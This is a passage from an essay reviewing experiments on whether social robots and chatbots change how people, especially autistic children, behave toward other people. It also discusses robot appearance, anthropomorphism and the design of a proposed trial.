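Other experiments have found large effects on how people treat each other, but the robot was still present. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 153 people played a railway-building game on tablets in teams of three people and a NAO robot. If one player failed, the whole team failed the round, and the game was secretly rigged so that every player, including the robot, failed twice.

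People played a game in teams that included a robot. In some groups the robot admitted its mistakes ("Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round"), told stories about itself and made bad jokes. In others it made neutral remarks, such as how many rounds the team had completed, and in the rest it said nothing at the end of a round. People with the self-revealing robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between the people. Those with the self-revealing robot also described their groups as more positive and more fun, but not as more supportive.

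This is strong evidence that what a robot says can get strangers talking, because the robots in the first two conditions spoke equally often and for about the same time. It doesn't show that admitting mistakes was the cause, since the stories and jokes might have had the same effect. The self-revealing robot also didn't lead people to share the talking more equally than the neutral one did.

A robot can have a similar effect without speaking or having a face. The robot Kip looks like a desk lamp and has two motors that let it turn and lean. In *Human-human-robot interaction* (Rifinski, Erel and colleagues, 2020), 60 students debated in pairs whether to ban late-night alcohol sales, with Kip on a small table between them. A hidden operator made it lean towards whoever was speaking, turn towards whoever was listening, or just move gently up and down as if breathing.

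When Kip responded to either the speaker or the listener, the students liked their partners more and rated them as more similar to themselves and more engaged in the conversation. They smiled at each other more only when Kip attended to the speaker. One participant said of Kip, "I didn't feel that he could think, but I felt that he respected me." This fits Clark and Fischer's idea that people respond to a character while remaining aware of the machine, though the remark is odd if taken literally.

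Kip's behaviour accounted for just over half of the variation in how much students liked their partners, a surprisingly large effect for a lamp-like robot. The effect is less certain than it appears, because the analysis treated the 60 students as independent. They took part in 30 pairs, and people in the same conversation tend to form similar impressions of it. Traeger's analysis did allow for people being in the same group.

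Some of these effects are unwelcome. PsyPost's *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* describes an experiment in which a lamp-like robot nodded or shook its head at pairs of people. Partners felt closer to each other when it treated them equally, even if it disagreed with both, and more distant when it agreed with only one. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, a robot's supportive remarks encouraged contributions from team outsiders but suppressed supportive behaviour among insiders, perhaps because they felt the robot was already providing encouragement.

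None of this shows that people treat each other differently once the robot has gone. In Rifinski's experiment, the students rated each other after the responsive gestures had stopped, but Kip was still on the table. A robot may change how people behave while it is present without changing how they behave later. To test whether the effect lasts, researchers could bring Traeger's groups back a week later to play a different game without a robot, and could also put some of the players with new teammates.

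Even a temporary effect could be useful. If the girl talks to her brother more while a robot is there, she gets more practice talking to a person. The robot is then a mediator in Dautenhahn's sense, and any lasting benefit would come from her conversations with her brother.

### Robots as examples

People also learn by copying, and a robot might set an example unintentionally. In *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021), 61 children aged 8 to 10 each took turns with a robot to play four rounds of a game against a computer. After each round, the child and the robot could give away stickers. Children who saw a very generous robot gave away more than those who saw a less generous one. They also thought that more children share, so the robot may have changed their idea of what is normal.

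In the first round only, the generous robot made children more likely to give any stickers. Its effect on how many they gave was clearest in the last round. Children may have needed only one example to start sharing, and then may have kept adjusting the amount to match the robot. But the robot was still playing, so some children may have wanted to keep up with it or look good in front of it. Because both robots gave something away, the comparison doesn't show whether the generous one made children more generous or the other made them less generous.

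*Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents* (Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which children shared less after watching a robot behave antisocially.

Hu's own experiment tested whether adults who receive help from a robot go on to help a person. The 401 participants played an online game in which they moved around a grid collecting tokens and could get trapped in a room. When they were trapped, another player, labelled as a robot or a human, freed them. In later rounds, they met a different player who was trapped. The instructions did not mention helping, and it earned no points. Hu and colleagues conclude that a robot's help can inspire people to help others.

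This seems to conflict with the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a helpful computer partner did not make people more generous to a stranger. The results may differ because nobody had told Hu's players how to free someone, so being rescued showed them that it was possible and how to do it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the robot drew attention to a kind of help people might otherwise have missed. In the money game that Velez used, everyone already knew how to be generous. A robot may therefore be better at showing people how to help than at making them want to. Hu's "robot" was only a figure on a screen, and the "human" player was a replay of someone's earlier moves.

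A friendly gesture from a robot may not make people any kinder to other people. People often help someone more readily after that person has touched them. In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, a robot touched some participants, and the human experimenter later needed help. About half of the participants helped, whether or not the robot had touched them. Earlier studies had likewise found that a robot's touch made no difference to donations to the Red Cross. This may be because people feel warmer towards whoever touched them, which would benefit the robot but not the experimenter. The null result is useful because the experiment measured kindness towards someone who had played no part in the gesture.

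Robots can also set an example of unfair treatment. Hitron, Morag and Erel (2023), in *Implications of AI Bias in HRI*, examined whether a biased robot makes people think in stereotypes. NoCamels reports that a lamp-like robot moderated debates between a man and a woman, and always gave the man more time and named him the winner. All but one participant called the robot fair, and they justified its decisions by saying, for instance, that the men stood straighter or were stronger. They knew the robot had learned from examples people provided. This is worrying, but justifying a robot's decision does not show that participants would later treat women worse themselves.

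### Giving orders to machines

Parents worry more that a robot will let bad manners go uncorrected than that it will set a bad example. A voice assistant obeys a child who never says "please", so the child may start to speak to people in the same way. Parents in Garg and Sengupta's study reported something like this, but the study included no similar families without an assistant, so we can't tell whether the children would have shouted anyway.

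Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, watched children pick up a new habit of speech. The 22 children, aged 5 to 10, talked to a character on a tablet, which a hidden researcher controlled. It told them that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that they could say "bungo" to speed it up. All the children learned to do this, 14 of them without a reminder. Other partners then slowed down too, without mentioning the word:

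| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 |
| A researcher the child did not know | 4 of 22 |
| A parent, at home (parents' reports) | 11 of 20 |

The habit carried over to people, but selectively. Children said "bungo" to the characters matter-of-factly, whereas 11 of the 13 who used it with a parent did so playfully, often laughing. Several parents called it an inside joke. Most children waited politely through the researcher's very slow questions, though some smirked or glanced at their parents. Only two of the children who had just said "bungo" to a parent also said it to the researcher.

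Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children judge which ways of speaking suit which people. That is plausible, but the researcher differed from the parents in other ways. She slowed down for only three questions, and her interview covered topics such as whether we should treat people and robots the same way, which may have reminded the children of the difference. The girl's classmate is neither a parent nor an adult stranger, so we can't tell from the study whether she would try the word on him.

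"Bungo" was also new to the children and had no history of being rude. A bossy tone might carry over differently, because a child can use one without noticing, whereas saying an invented word is usually deliberate. In the University of Washington's *Alexa, Siri make kids bossier* (2021), Hiniker acknowledges that talking to such devices might still subtly affect children's tone or choice of words with other people.

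Adults may pick up a robot's manner of speaking and use it with other people. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot encouraged people politely or impolitely, and this influenced how they then encouraged others. But those people were copying how the robot spoke to them, whereas parents fear that children will speak to people the way they speak to the robot. In response to such fears, some researchers have called for devices to have a "politeness mode". This is a reasonable precaution, but calling for it is not evidence that children who say "please" to a device say it more often to people.

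Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while the parents worry about years of giving orders. A short experiment may pick up a strong reaction to a surprising snub that wears off after ten minutes, and it may miss a habit of barking commands that might become obvious only after a year. Such experiments are therefore a poor test of whether voice assistants make children rude.

### Cruelty to robots

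Based on the evidence so far, Guingrich and Graziano think mistreating machines is more likely to be practice than relief, so people who do it will treat other people worse. None of the three studies they cite for this involved cruelty to a robot. Garg and Sengupta's study of families relied partly on parents' impressions. In Hiniker's study, children mostly used a harmless word affectionately or kept it to themselves. The third study found that people who talked to the chatbot Replika gradually began to write more like it, but they might have kept writing to their friends exactly as before.

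Guingrich and Graziano also cite a finding that people feel fewer negative emotions and less desire to retaliate when dealing with artificial agents than with people. Someone who kicks a robot may therefore be bored or curious rather than angry. If so, he has not practised acting on anger, and the kick may have little to do with how he behaves in a quarrel. But he may be getting used to hurting things casually, which could be worse if he thinks they feel it.

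A survey could not show whether abusing robots makes people unkind to other people. Even if it found that people who abuse robots are also unkind to others, their unkindness might have come first. The experiments in which people shocked a robot or watched a man choke the robot dinosaur Pleo don't answer the question either, because they examined how people treat or feel about robots, not how they later treat people.

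Researchers could adapt the exclusion experiment to test whether untrained conduct carries over from robots to people. They could ask half of the participants to insult a robot whenever it made a mistake and the other half to correct it politely. Each participant would then work in another room with a person who made similar mistakes, and raters who didn't know which group the participant was in would score how harshly he or she responded. The first group should be harsher if practice carries over, or gentler if insulting the robot brings relief. To test the schema view as well, the researchers would need to ask all participants beforehand how much they thought the robot could feel.

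## Whether a more human-like robot brings more transfer

Nobody seems to have tested whether an android or a plain robot is more likely to help the girl greet her classmate. To test this, researchers would have to teach similar children the same skill with each robot and then observe how they behave with people. Researchers have instead compared how children behave towards robots with different looks, asked adults whether a chatbot affected their social lives, and measured what adults think of other people after seeing or reading about a human-like machine.

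### One robot in different clothes

The simplest way to test the effect of a robot's appearance is to change its outfit and nothing else. Robins, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2004) did this in *Robots as Assistive Technology* with Robota, a 45-centimetre doll that could move its arms, legs and head. They dressed it either as a pretty girl with an uncovered face or in plain clothes and a featureless mask. Four autistic children aged 5 to 10 each met the doll about 13 times at their school in Essex, for around three minutes at a time. It danced to music or copied the child's movements, and the investigator secretly controlled the copying from a laptop.

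For each second of video, the researchers noted whether the child was looking at, touching, imitating or staying close to the doll. At first the children interacted more with the plain version, but over the months they got used to both. Robins, Dautenhahn and Dubowski (2004), in *Investigating Autistic Children’s Attitudes Towards Strangers with the Theatrical Robot*, made the same comparison with a life-size "robot" played by a person. Children responded more socially to it when it looked plain and robotic than when it had full human features.

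Both results fit the rehearsal view, according to which a human-like robot may put learners off at first. But if children soon stop minding a human-like face, the choice of face matters only for the first few sessions.

Some of the children also began to share the doll with the investigator or their carer, mostly when it wore the plain outfit. If larger studies found the same, a plain robot might be better at leading children to interact with people. However, two of the children did this the first time they saw the plain outfit, after meeting the girl doll several times, so they may have wanted to show someone that its face had disappeared. The doll was also still in the room, so the children were using it as a mediator. Robins and colleagues say that four children are too few to tell whether the outfit was responsible.

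Human-like clothes on the NAO robot had the opposite effect in *Effects of robots' intonation and bodily appearance on robot-mediated communicative treatment outcomes* (van Straten, Smeekens and colleagues, 2017). Eight children aged 4 to 8, from the Dutch trial of pivotal response treatment, played puzzle games in which they had to ask the robot for missing pieces. Four met NAO as it normally looks, and four met it in a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers. Each child played once with the robot speaking with normal intonation and once with it speaking at a single pitch.

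A rater watched the videos and scored how interested, happy and well behaved the children were. Those who met the clothed robot showed more interest and had better scores overall. Children tended to be happier when the voice matched the body, whether both were human-like or both mechanical. But neither the clothes nor the voice affected how much prompting the children needed, which was the only measure of skill. The children had little room to improve, because they had already had this treatment and needed less than 9 per cent of the available prompts.

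These findings could easily be wrong. Three of the eight children did not follow the group's pattern for happiness, and the researchers used a statistical standard under which up to a quarter of positive findings may be false. They also didn't test how the children talked to people afterwards. Eight children is still a fairly large sample for this kind of research, since published studies of robot treatment for autistic children usually tested three or four, according to van Straten and colleagues.

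The two sets of results may be compatible. The mask hid Robota's face, and the clothes hid NAO's joints and mechanical parts, so in both studies the children preferred the version with less to look at. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that clothes may stop children from being distracted by the robot's body. If so, a simpler appearance helps at the start, and a designer can sometimes make a robot simpler by making it more human-like. Researchers could test this by trying both the mask and the clothes on the same robot.

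*Do different robot appearances change emotion recognition in children with ASD?* compares outfits on another robot, CASTOR. A robot-like outfit held autistic children's attention best, at about 73 per cent. That helps keep a child in the room, but a child who watches the robot closely may still not learn what it is meant to teach.

### Androids and simpler robots

In *Social skills training using multiple humanoid robots for individuals with autism*, Takata and colleagues argue that skills learned with an android may carry over better to daily life because an android can smile, nod and move its forehead as people do. This argument applies Thorndike's idea of shared elements to the face. They cite the earlier android interview programmes as evidence. But their participants worked with both the android and the much simpler CommU in the same sessions, so any benefit could have come from either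 robot.

Dubois-Sage and colleagues describe a study in which autistic adults practised job interviews with either an android or a person. The android group improved more in posture, gaze, voice volume and facial expressions. This complicates the argument that human likeness produces transfer, because if likeness were all that mattered, practice with a person should have worked better. Perhaps likeness helps only up to a point, or perhaps people feel less embarrassed in front of a machine and so practise more freely. The study included no simpler robot, so it can't show whether the android's realistic face contributed anything.

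Simple robots have had similar successes. In Kumazaki's study, joint attention carried over to people from CommU, a toy-like robot only about 30 centimetres tall. *The impact of robotic intervention on joint attention in children with autism* reports that the robot helped autistic children more than children without autism, which would fit the idea that a simple partner is most useful to children who find people hard to follow. A near-human appearance is therefore not necessary for near transfer, although an android might have done better.

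CommU resembles a person in having movable eyes, but the rest of its face is fairly still. The android that Takata used has 12 separate movements for facial expression alone, but a mobile forehead adds little to a lesson about following someone's gaze. If Thorndike was right, a robot may need to resemble people only in the cue that the lesson is about. For the girl's greeting, that would mean the turn of the head, the hello and the pause afterwards. A more expressive face should matter more to someone learning to read emotions. This rule is plausible and would cost designers little to follow, but no study has tested it.

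The research from Genoa suggests that a more human-like robot brings more transfer, since iCub improved theory of mind and Cozmo did not. However, the two robots also differ in size, movement and abilities.

### Three weeks with a chatbot

On the schema view, transfer depends on whether the user sees a mind in the machine, whatever it looks like. One experiment on this question used a chatbot instead of a robot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them either to type messages to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished, 78 with the chatbot and 77 with the games, did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

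Overall, the chatbot made no detectable difference to people's loneliness or to their social health, as measured by a questionnaire on topics such as friendships and belonging. Its users also reported no more effect on their relationships than the people who played word games. But each group had fewer than 80 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, and the chatbot may have had a smaller effect.

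The chatbot seemed to increase people's wish for company. After a week, its users scored 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players, and the gap was similar after two weeks. By day 21 there was no reliable difference. Guingrich and Graziano describe this wish as a desire to connect with other people. But participants were asked only whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so some may have had the chatbot in mind. If most were thinking of people, the result is evidence against displacement, the idea that easy company makes people less interested in each other.

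Four weeks after the experiment, 22 per cent of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62 per cent of the word-game players. This is reassuring about people who are paid to try a chatbot, but less informative about those who seek one out.

How much the participants anthropomorphised Replika mattered more for the schema view. They rated how much Replika could feel, plan and be conscious, and how human it seemed. They also rated how harmful or helpful it had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The researchers measured the size of the impact as the distance from the neutral answer, 4, so a 2 and a 6 counted equally.

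People who anthropomorphised the chatbot more reported a larger impact (correlation 0.52). Most of them evidently thought the chatbot had done them good, because anthropomorphism correlated even more strongly with saying that it had helped (0.71 on day 21).

Guingrich and Graziano then tested a chain of influence. They proposed that people who want company see more of a human in the chatbot, and that it therefore affects their relationships more. Statisticians call the middle link a mediator. The researchers estimated each link separately:

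| Link | Chatbot | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| From wanting company on day 1 to anthropomorphism | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| From anthropomorphism to reported impact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Indirect effect: the two links multiplied | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Direct effect: the part that bypasses anthropomorphism | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.29 | 0.19 |

For the chatbot, each one-unit increase in wanting company was associated with 0.54 units more anthropomorphism, and each one-unit increase in anthropomorphism with 0.30 units more reported impact. Multiplying the two gives about 0.16, so anthropomorphism could account for a little over half of the total association of 0.29 between wanting company and reporting an impact.

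As in the Turkish friendship experiments, the result shows cause and effect only if both links are causal. The study randomly assigned who got the chatbot, but it did not randomise how much participants anthropomorphised it. Participants who already had a favourable view of AI on day 1 tended to anthropomorphise Replika more, and they may also have been readier to say that it had helped them. In that case, their attitude to AI would explain both answers.

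The finding about impact also rests on participants' own answers to two questions, in the same survey as the questions about anthropomorphism. Some of the anthropomorphism items were rather flattering, such as whether the chatbot seemed "lively" or "responsive", so someone who had enjoyed the chats could have given high marks throughout. If anthropomorphism had changed people's relationships, we might also expect it to have changed their social health, but anthropomorphism and social health were not reliably related.

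The word games raise the most serious doubt. Some players anthropomorphised the games too, perhaps treating them as opponents, and those who did so more reported more impact on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33). The difference between 0.52 and 0.33 could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. In the analysis of the chain, the link from anthropomorphism to impact was practically the same for both tasks. People seem unlikely to practise social behaviour on Wordle and then use it with their families, so at least part of the link probably comes from how people fill in questionnaires.

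The clearest difference was in the first link, where people who wanted company saw more of a mind in the chatbot but not in the word games. This supports the three-factor theory's claim that people anthropomorphise partly because they want company, although those who scored higher on a standard loneliness scale did not anthropomorphise the chatbot more. The finding is much more informative about who sees a mind in a machine than about what happens to their behaviour afterwards.

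A larger trial varied how human the chatbot sounded. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a version that used text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in both its tone and what it said. They measured participants' loneliness and how much they socialised with people.

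In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than those who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale. But they had adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, and the voices led people to use it for longer. Someone who used the engaging voice for six minutes a day was about average, while someone who typed for that long was unusually keen, so the adjustment compared different sorts of people. In a revised version, they report no significant effect of the assigned condition.

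With more than 300 people for each way of talking, this is fairly good evidence that a more human-like voice makes no large difference to how much people say they socialise, at least over a month. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and socialised less, but heavy use may not have been the cause, because a bad month can make someone both lonelier and keener to chat. Nobody in either chatbot trial was practising a skill to use with people.

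### A dancing robot and the treatment of workers

Kim and McGill randomly assigned people to see a robot behave in ways that suggested more or less of a mind, then measured their attitudes to other people. In one experiment, 195 people watched a short video of Atlas, a two-legged robot. Half saw it dance to music, and half saw it run and jump over obstacles. Everyone then read the same description of its use in search and rescue. Those who had seen it dance attributed more of a mind to it.

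In what looked like a separate survey, the participants read about three ways a company might treat its workers: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms, or making them wear a wristband that tracked and timed their every movement. On a seven-point scale, average support was 3.04 among those who had seen the robot dance and 2.64 among those who had seen it do parkour. The gap of about 0.4 standard deviations is not trivial, but both groups opposed the proposals on average.

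The dancing did not convince many people that Atlas had feelings. Their average rating for its capacity for emotion was 1.76 out of 7, compared with 1.45 for the parkour version, both near the bottom of the scale. It is a little surprising that such a weak impression of a mind would be enough for assimilation. The dance may have affected people in some other way, although a separate check found no difference in their mood or in how threatened they felt.

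The second experiment is better evidence for the theory, because it produced a result that other explanations do not easily predict. This time 451 people watched one of the same two videos. For half of them, the description added that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, and could detect heat. They then rated people in general on statements such as that a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher scores mean that people seemed less human:

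| Description of Atlas | After the dance | After the parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Superhuman vision added | 2.83 | 3.16 |

Atlas's dance made people seem less human when the robot had ordinary abilities, but more human when it had superhuman vision. This reversal makes sense if participants treated the ordinary robot as a poor example of a person and the superhuman one as something to compare people with. Simply feeling inferior to a clever machine would not explain it, because the extra abilities should then have made people seem even less human.

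A third experiment, with 651 people, separated the effect of a program's apparent ability to feel from that of its ability to think. Participants read about a therapy program that responded to emotions, a program that made medical diagnoses, or a simple tool for analysing surveys. They saw people in general as less human after reading about the therapy program (3.12) than after reading about the diagnosis program (2.92) or the survey tool (2.86). Practice robots that teach emotions are more like the therapy program, since they often express feelings and respond to the learner's. A robot that says it is proud of the girl may therefore carry more risk of assimilation than one that marks her sums.

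So far the participants had only stated their attitudes. In two further experiments they made choices with real consequences, though they read about a machine rather than watching one:

- Among 280 people who could win a gift card, 65 per cent chose Amazon over Costco after reading that AI was good at understanding emotions, compared with 52 per cent after reading about its limits. All of them had just read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses.
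- Among 331 people who received a 25-cent bonus, 37 per cent gave it to a mental health fund for customer service staff after reading about a virtual assistant that responded to customers' emotions. Half did so after reading about one that summarised customers' details.

A supplementary experiment by Kim and McGill came closest to varying appearance. They showed 844 people a furniture website, with or without a mascot that had eyes and limbs and spoke in the first person. When the site had an AI designer, people who saw the human-like version pledged 1,318 of 5,000 points to a housing charity, compared with 1,716 among those who saw the other version. On a site without AI, the mascot made no reliable difference. Human-like features apparently matter only when there seems to be some intelligence behind them. However, the human-like AI also conversed freely, while the other offered a menu,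 so its appearance may not have caused the difference in pledges.

These experiments are good evidence that a brief impression of a machine can slightly change how adults judge strangers a few minutes later. They don't show whether the change lasts. Participants also didn't meet a robot or practise anything, so the experiments don't show whether a child who works with a robot for a month thinks any less of her classmates.

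The results also seem to conflict with the chatbot trial, in which participants who saw more of a mind in Replika said that it had improved their relationships. This may be because the Replika users were judging their own families and friends, whereas Kim and McGill asked about workers and people in general. It may also be that people don't notice when they become less considerate. If so, researchers can't detect assimilation by asking people whether a machine has affected their relationships, and have to observe people's behaviour instead.

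### The study that is missing

To find out whether a more human-like robot brings more transfer, researchers would need four groups of children. Two groups would practise greeting, one with a human-like robot and one with a plain robot. The other two would spend as long with the same robots on something unrelated, such as a drawing game. About a week after the last session, each child would meet a stranger in a room with no robot. The stranger would give the child ten chances to greet or reply, and raters would score a video of the meeting. Neither the stranger nor the raters should know which group the child was in.

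The drawing groups are there because a human-like robot might affect children even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose the groups had these average scores out of ten, which are invented:

| Robot | Practised greeting | Played the drawing game |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Plain | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Practice added 1.6 points with the human-like robot and 1.0 with the plain one, so the human-like robot brought 0.6 points more transfer. Comparing only the two groups that practised greeting would give a difference of 0.8 points, but 0.2 of that came from spending time with a human-like robot, whatever the children did with it. Statisticians call the 0.6 an interaction because it is the difference in the effect of practice between the two robots.

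Measuring an interaction requires a large sample. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, so that 0.6 points is 0.3 standard deviations. Researners comparing two groups would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² children in each, or roughly 175, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. An interaction involves four averages, each with its own random error, so the 2 at the front becomes a 4. The study then needs about 350 children in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in all. By comparison, the five trials in the 2026 meta-analysis of robot training had 151 children in total.

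Testing the children before the training as well would greatly reduce the number needed. If the scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score removes about half of the random variation, so about 180 children in each group would be enough. That is still more than 700 children in total, which would probably take many clinics and several years.

A clinic that only wants to know which robot to buy could leave out the drawing groups. It would need about 350 children in total, or about half that if the children were also tested beforehand. This simpler trial would not show why one robot worked better, but the clinic might not need to know. If the human-like robot were only slightly better, a cheap plain one would often be the sensible choice.

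Comparing an android with NAO would not isolate the effect of human likeness, because the two also differ in size, speed and reliability. It would be better to use one body with two faces and two voices, and to keep the words and timing identical, as Robins did with the doll's outfits. Using several such pairs would guard against one face happening to be off-putting.

The study could also test for assimilation by having each child divide some stickers between herself and the stranger after the greetings. If a human-like robot makes people seem less human, the children who spent time with it should give away fewer stickers than those who spent time with the plain robot, even if they greet the stranger more often.

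None of this would show whether it matters that the girl sees a mind in her robot, because researchers can't assign her that belief the way they assign her a robot. Asking every child what the robot thinks and feels would only produce another correlation like the one in the chatbot trial. It would be better to keep the robot's looks the same and vary what it says about itself. With some children it might say, "I was looking forward to seeing you," and with others, "This is session four." The researchers would then have to check that the children who heard the friendlier lines saw more of a mind in the robot. When Wallkötter and colleagues tried something similar with adults and a real NAO, the robot's friendlier behaviour made no reliable difference.
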